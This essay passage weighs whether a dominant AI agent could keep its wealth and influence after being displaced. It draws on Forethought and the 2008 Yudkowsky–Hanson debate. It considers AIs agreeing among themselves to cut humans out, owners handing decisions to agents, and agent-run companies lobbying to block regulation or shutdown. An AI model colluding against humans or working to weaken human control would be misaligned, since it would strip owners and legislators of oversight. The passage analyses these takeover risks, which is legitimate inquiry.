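If the danger to the agent falls by 50 percent a year, almost all of it comes in the first few years, and an agent that survives them is practically safe. Even if the danger falls by only 5 percent a year, the agent has a better than one in three chance of lasting forever.

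The agent could keep its position forever only if its rivals' yearly chance of displacing it fell all the way to zero. If that chance instead falls at the 50 percent rate but levels off at half a percent a year, because some universities and governments will always do research, displacement is certain again. But the agent would still have an even chance of lasting about 120 years, so its displacement could come too late to benefit anyone alive today.

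The assumption that a rival's chances depend on its share of research may be too pessimistic. Copying lets a small rival catch up without spending much, and a good idea can come from almost anywhere. High profits might also attract more research by outsiders, as Schumpeter expected. Still, the calculation shows that the many past cases of market leaders losing their position are a limited guide here, because IBM and Kodak never had most of the world's research capacity, so their rivals' chances didn't shrink in this way.

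### What the agent would keep

Suppose the skeptic is right, and a better agent takes all of the first one's customers after ten years. If the first agent had earned $10 billion a year and invested it at 5 percent, it would by then own about $126 billion of other assets. These would bring in $6.3 billion a year before tax for as long as its companies held them. The agent would therefore keep about two-fifths of its total income without having to be the best at anything. Human fortunes often shrink as heirs divide and spend them, but an agent that keeps reinvesting for the same company could avoid this.

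Forethought describes the same possibility on a much larger scale. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that briefly produced 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and it could keep them permanently, even after other countries had caught up with its technology.

A company can also use temporary dominance to gain political protection. Forethought expects a company with a monopoly on the best AI to lobby fiercely, fight antitrust cases and try to make the government depend on its services. These tactics can all be legal, and they could work, since politically connected firms have tended to stay at the top for longer. Creative destruction may therefore end the agent's advantage in business but leave much of its wealth and influence intact.

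### Who is in charge after a displacement

The skeptic also overlooks who takes over. When Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, people ran both Microsoft and Google. When one AI agent displaces another, customers may get better service at a lower price, but people don't regain control of any decisions. Competition could even reduce human control, because an owner who insists on approving every deal may lose business to one who lets the agent decide.

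Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, writing to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave each other behind than that AIs as a group won't leave humans behind. If rival models are only a few months apart, that is good evidence of how AIs compare with each other, but it has little bearing on how they compare with people.

Hanson answered that law would protect people. AIs would need property rights and enforceable contracts to deal with each other, so they would be reluctant to damage the institutions that also protect human owners. Yudkowsky thought human trade depends partly on an evolved sense of honor that AIs might lack, and that AIs could easily agree among themselves to cut out slow, unproductive humans. Hanson replied that AIs would find it far from easy to do that while keeping the institutions intact. Hanson's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's for an agent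 that obeys the law, because such an agent would not seize anyone's property even if it could.

Law also determines who may own property and make contracts. AI systems generally can't do either in their own name, so the agent's companies have human shareholders and directors, who can sell a business or switch the agent off. Legislators can tax its profits, limit what it may buy, or require a person to approve large transactions. Hanson suggested requiring developers to show, perhaps by taking out insurance, that they can pay for any harm their AIs do.

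This is the best reply to both gaps, but it contradicts the skeptic's sixth premise, that law contributes little. It also requires people to use the powers the law gives them. An owner who receives billions of dollars a year from an agent has little reason to switch it off, and the agent's companies can lobby legislators to leave the rules as they are.
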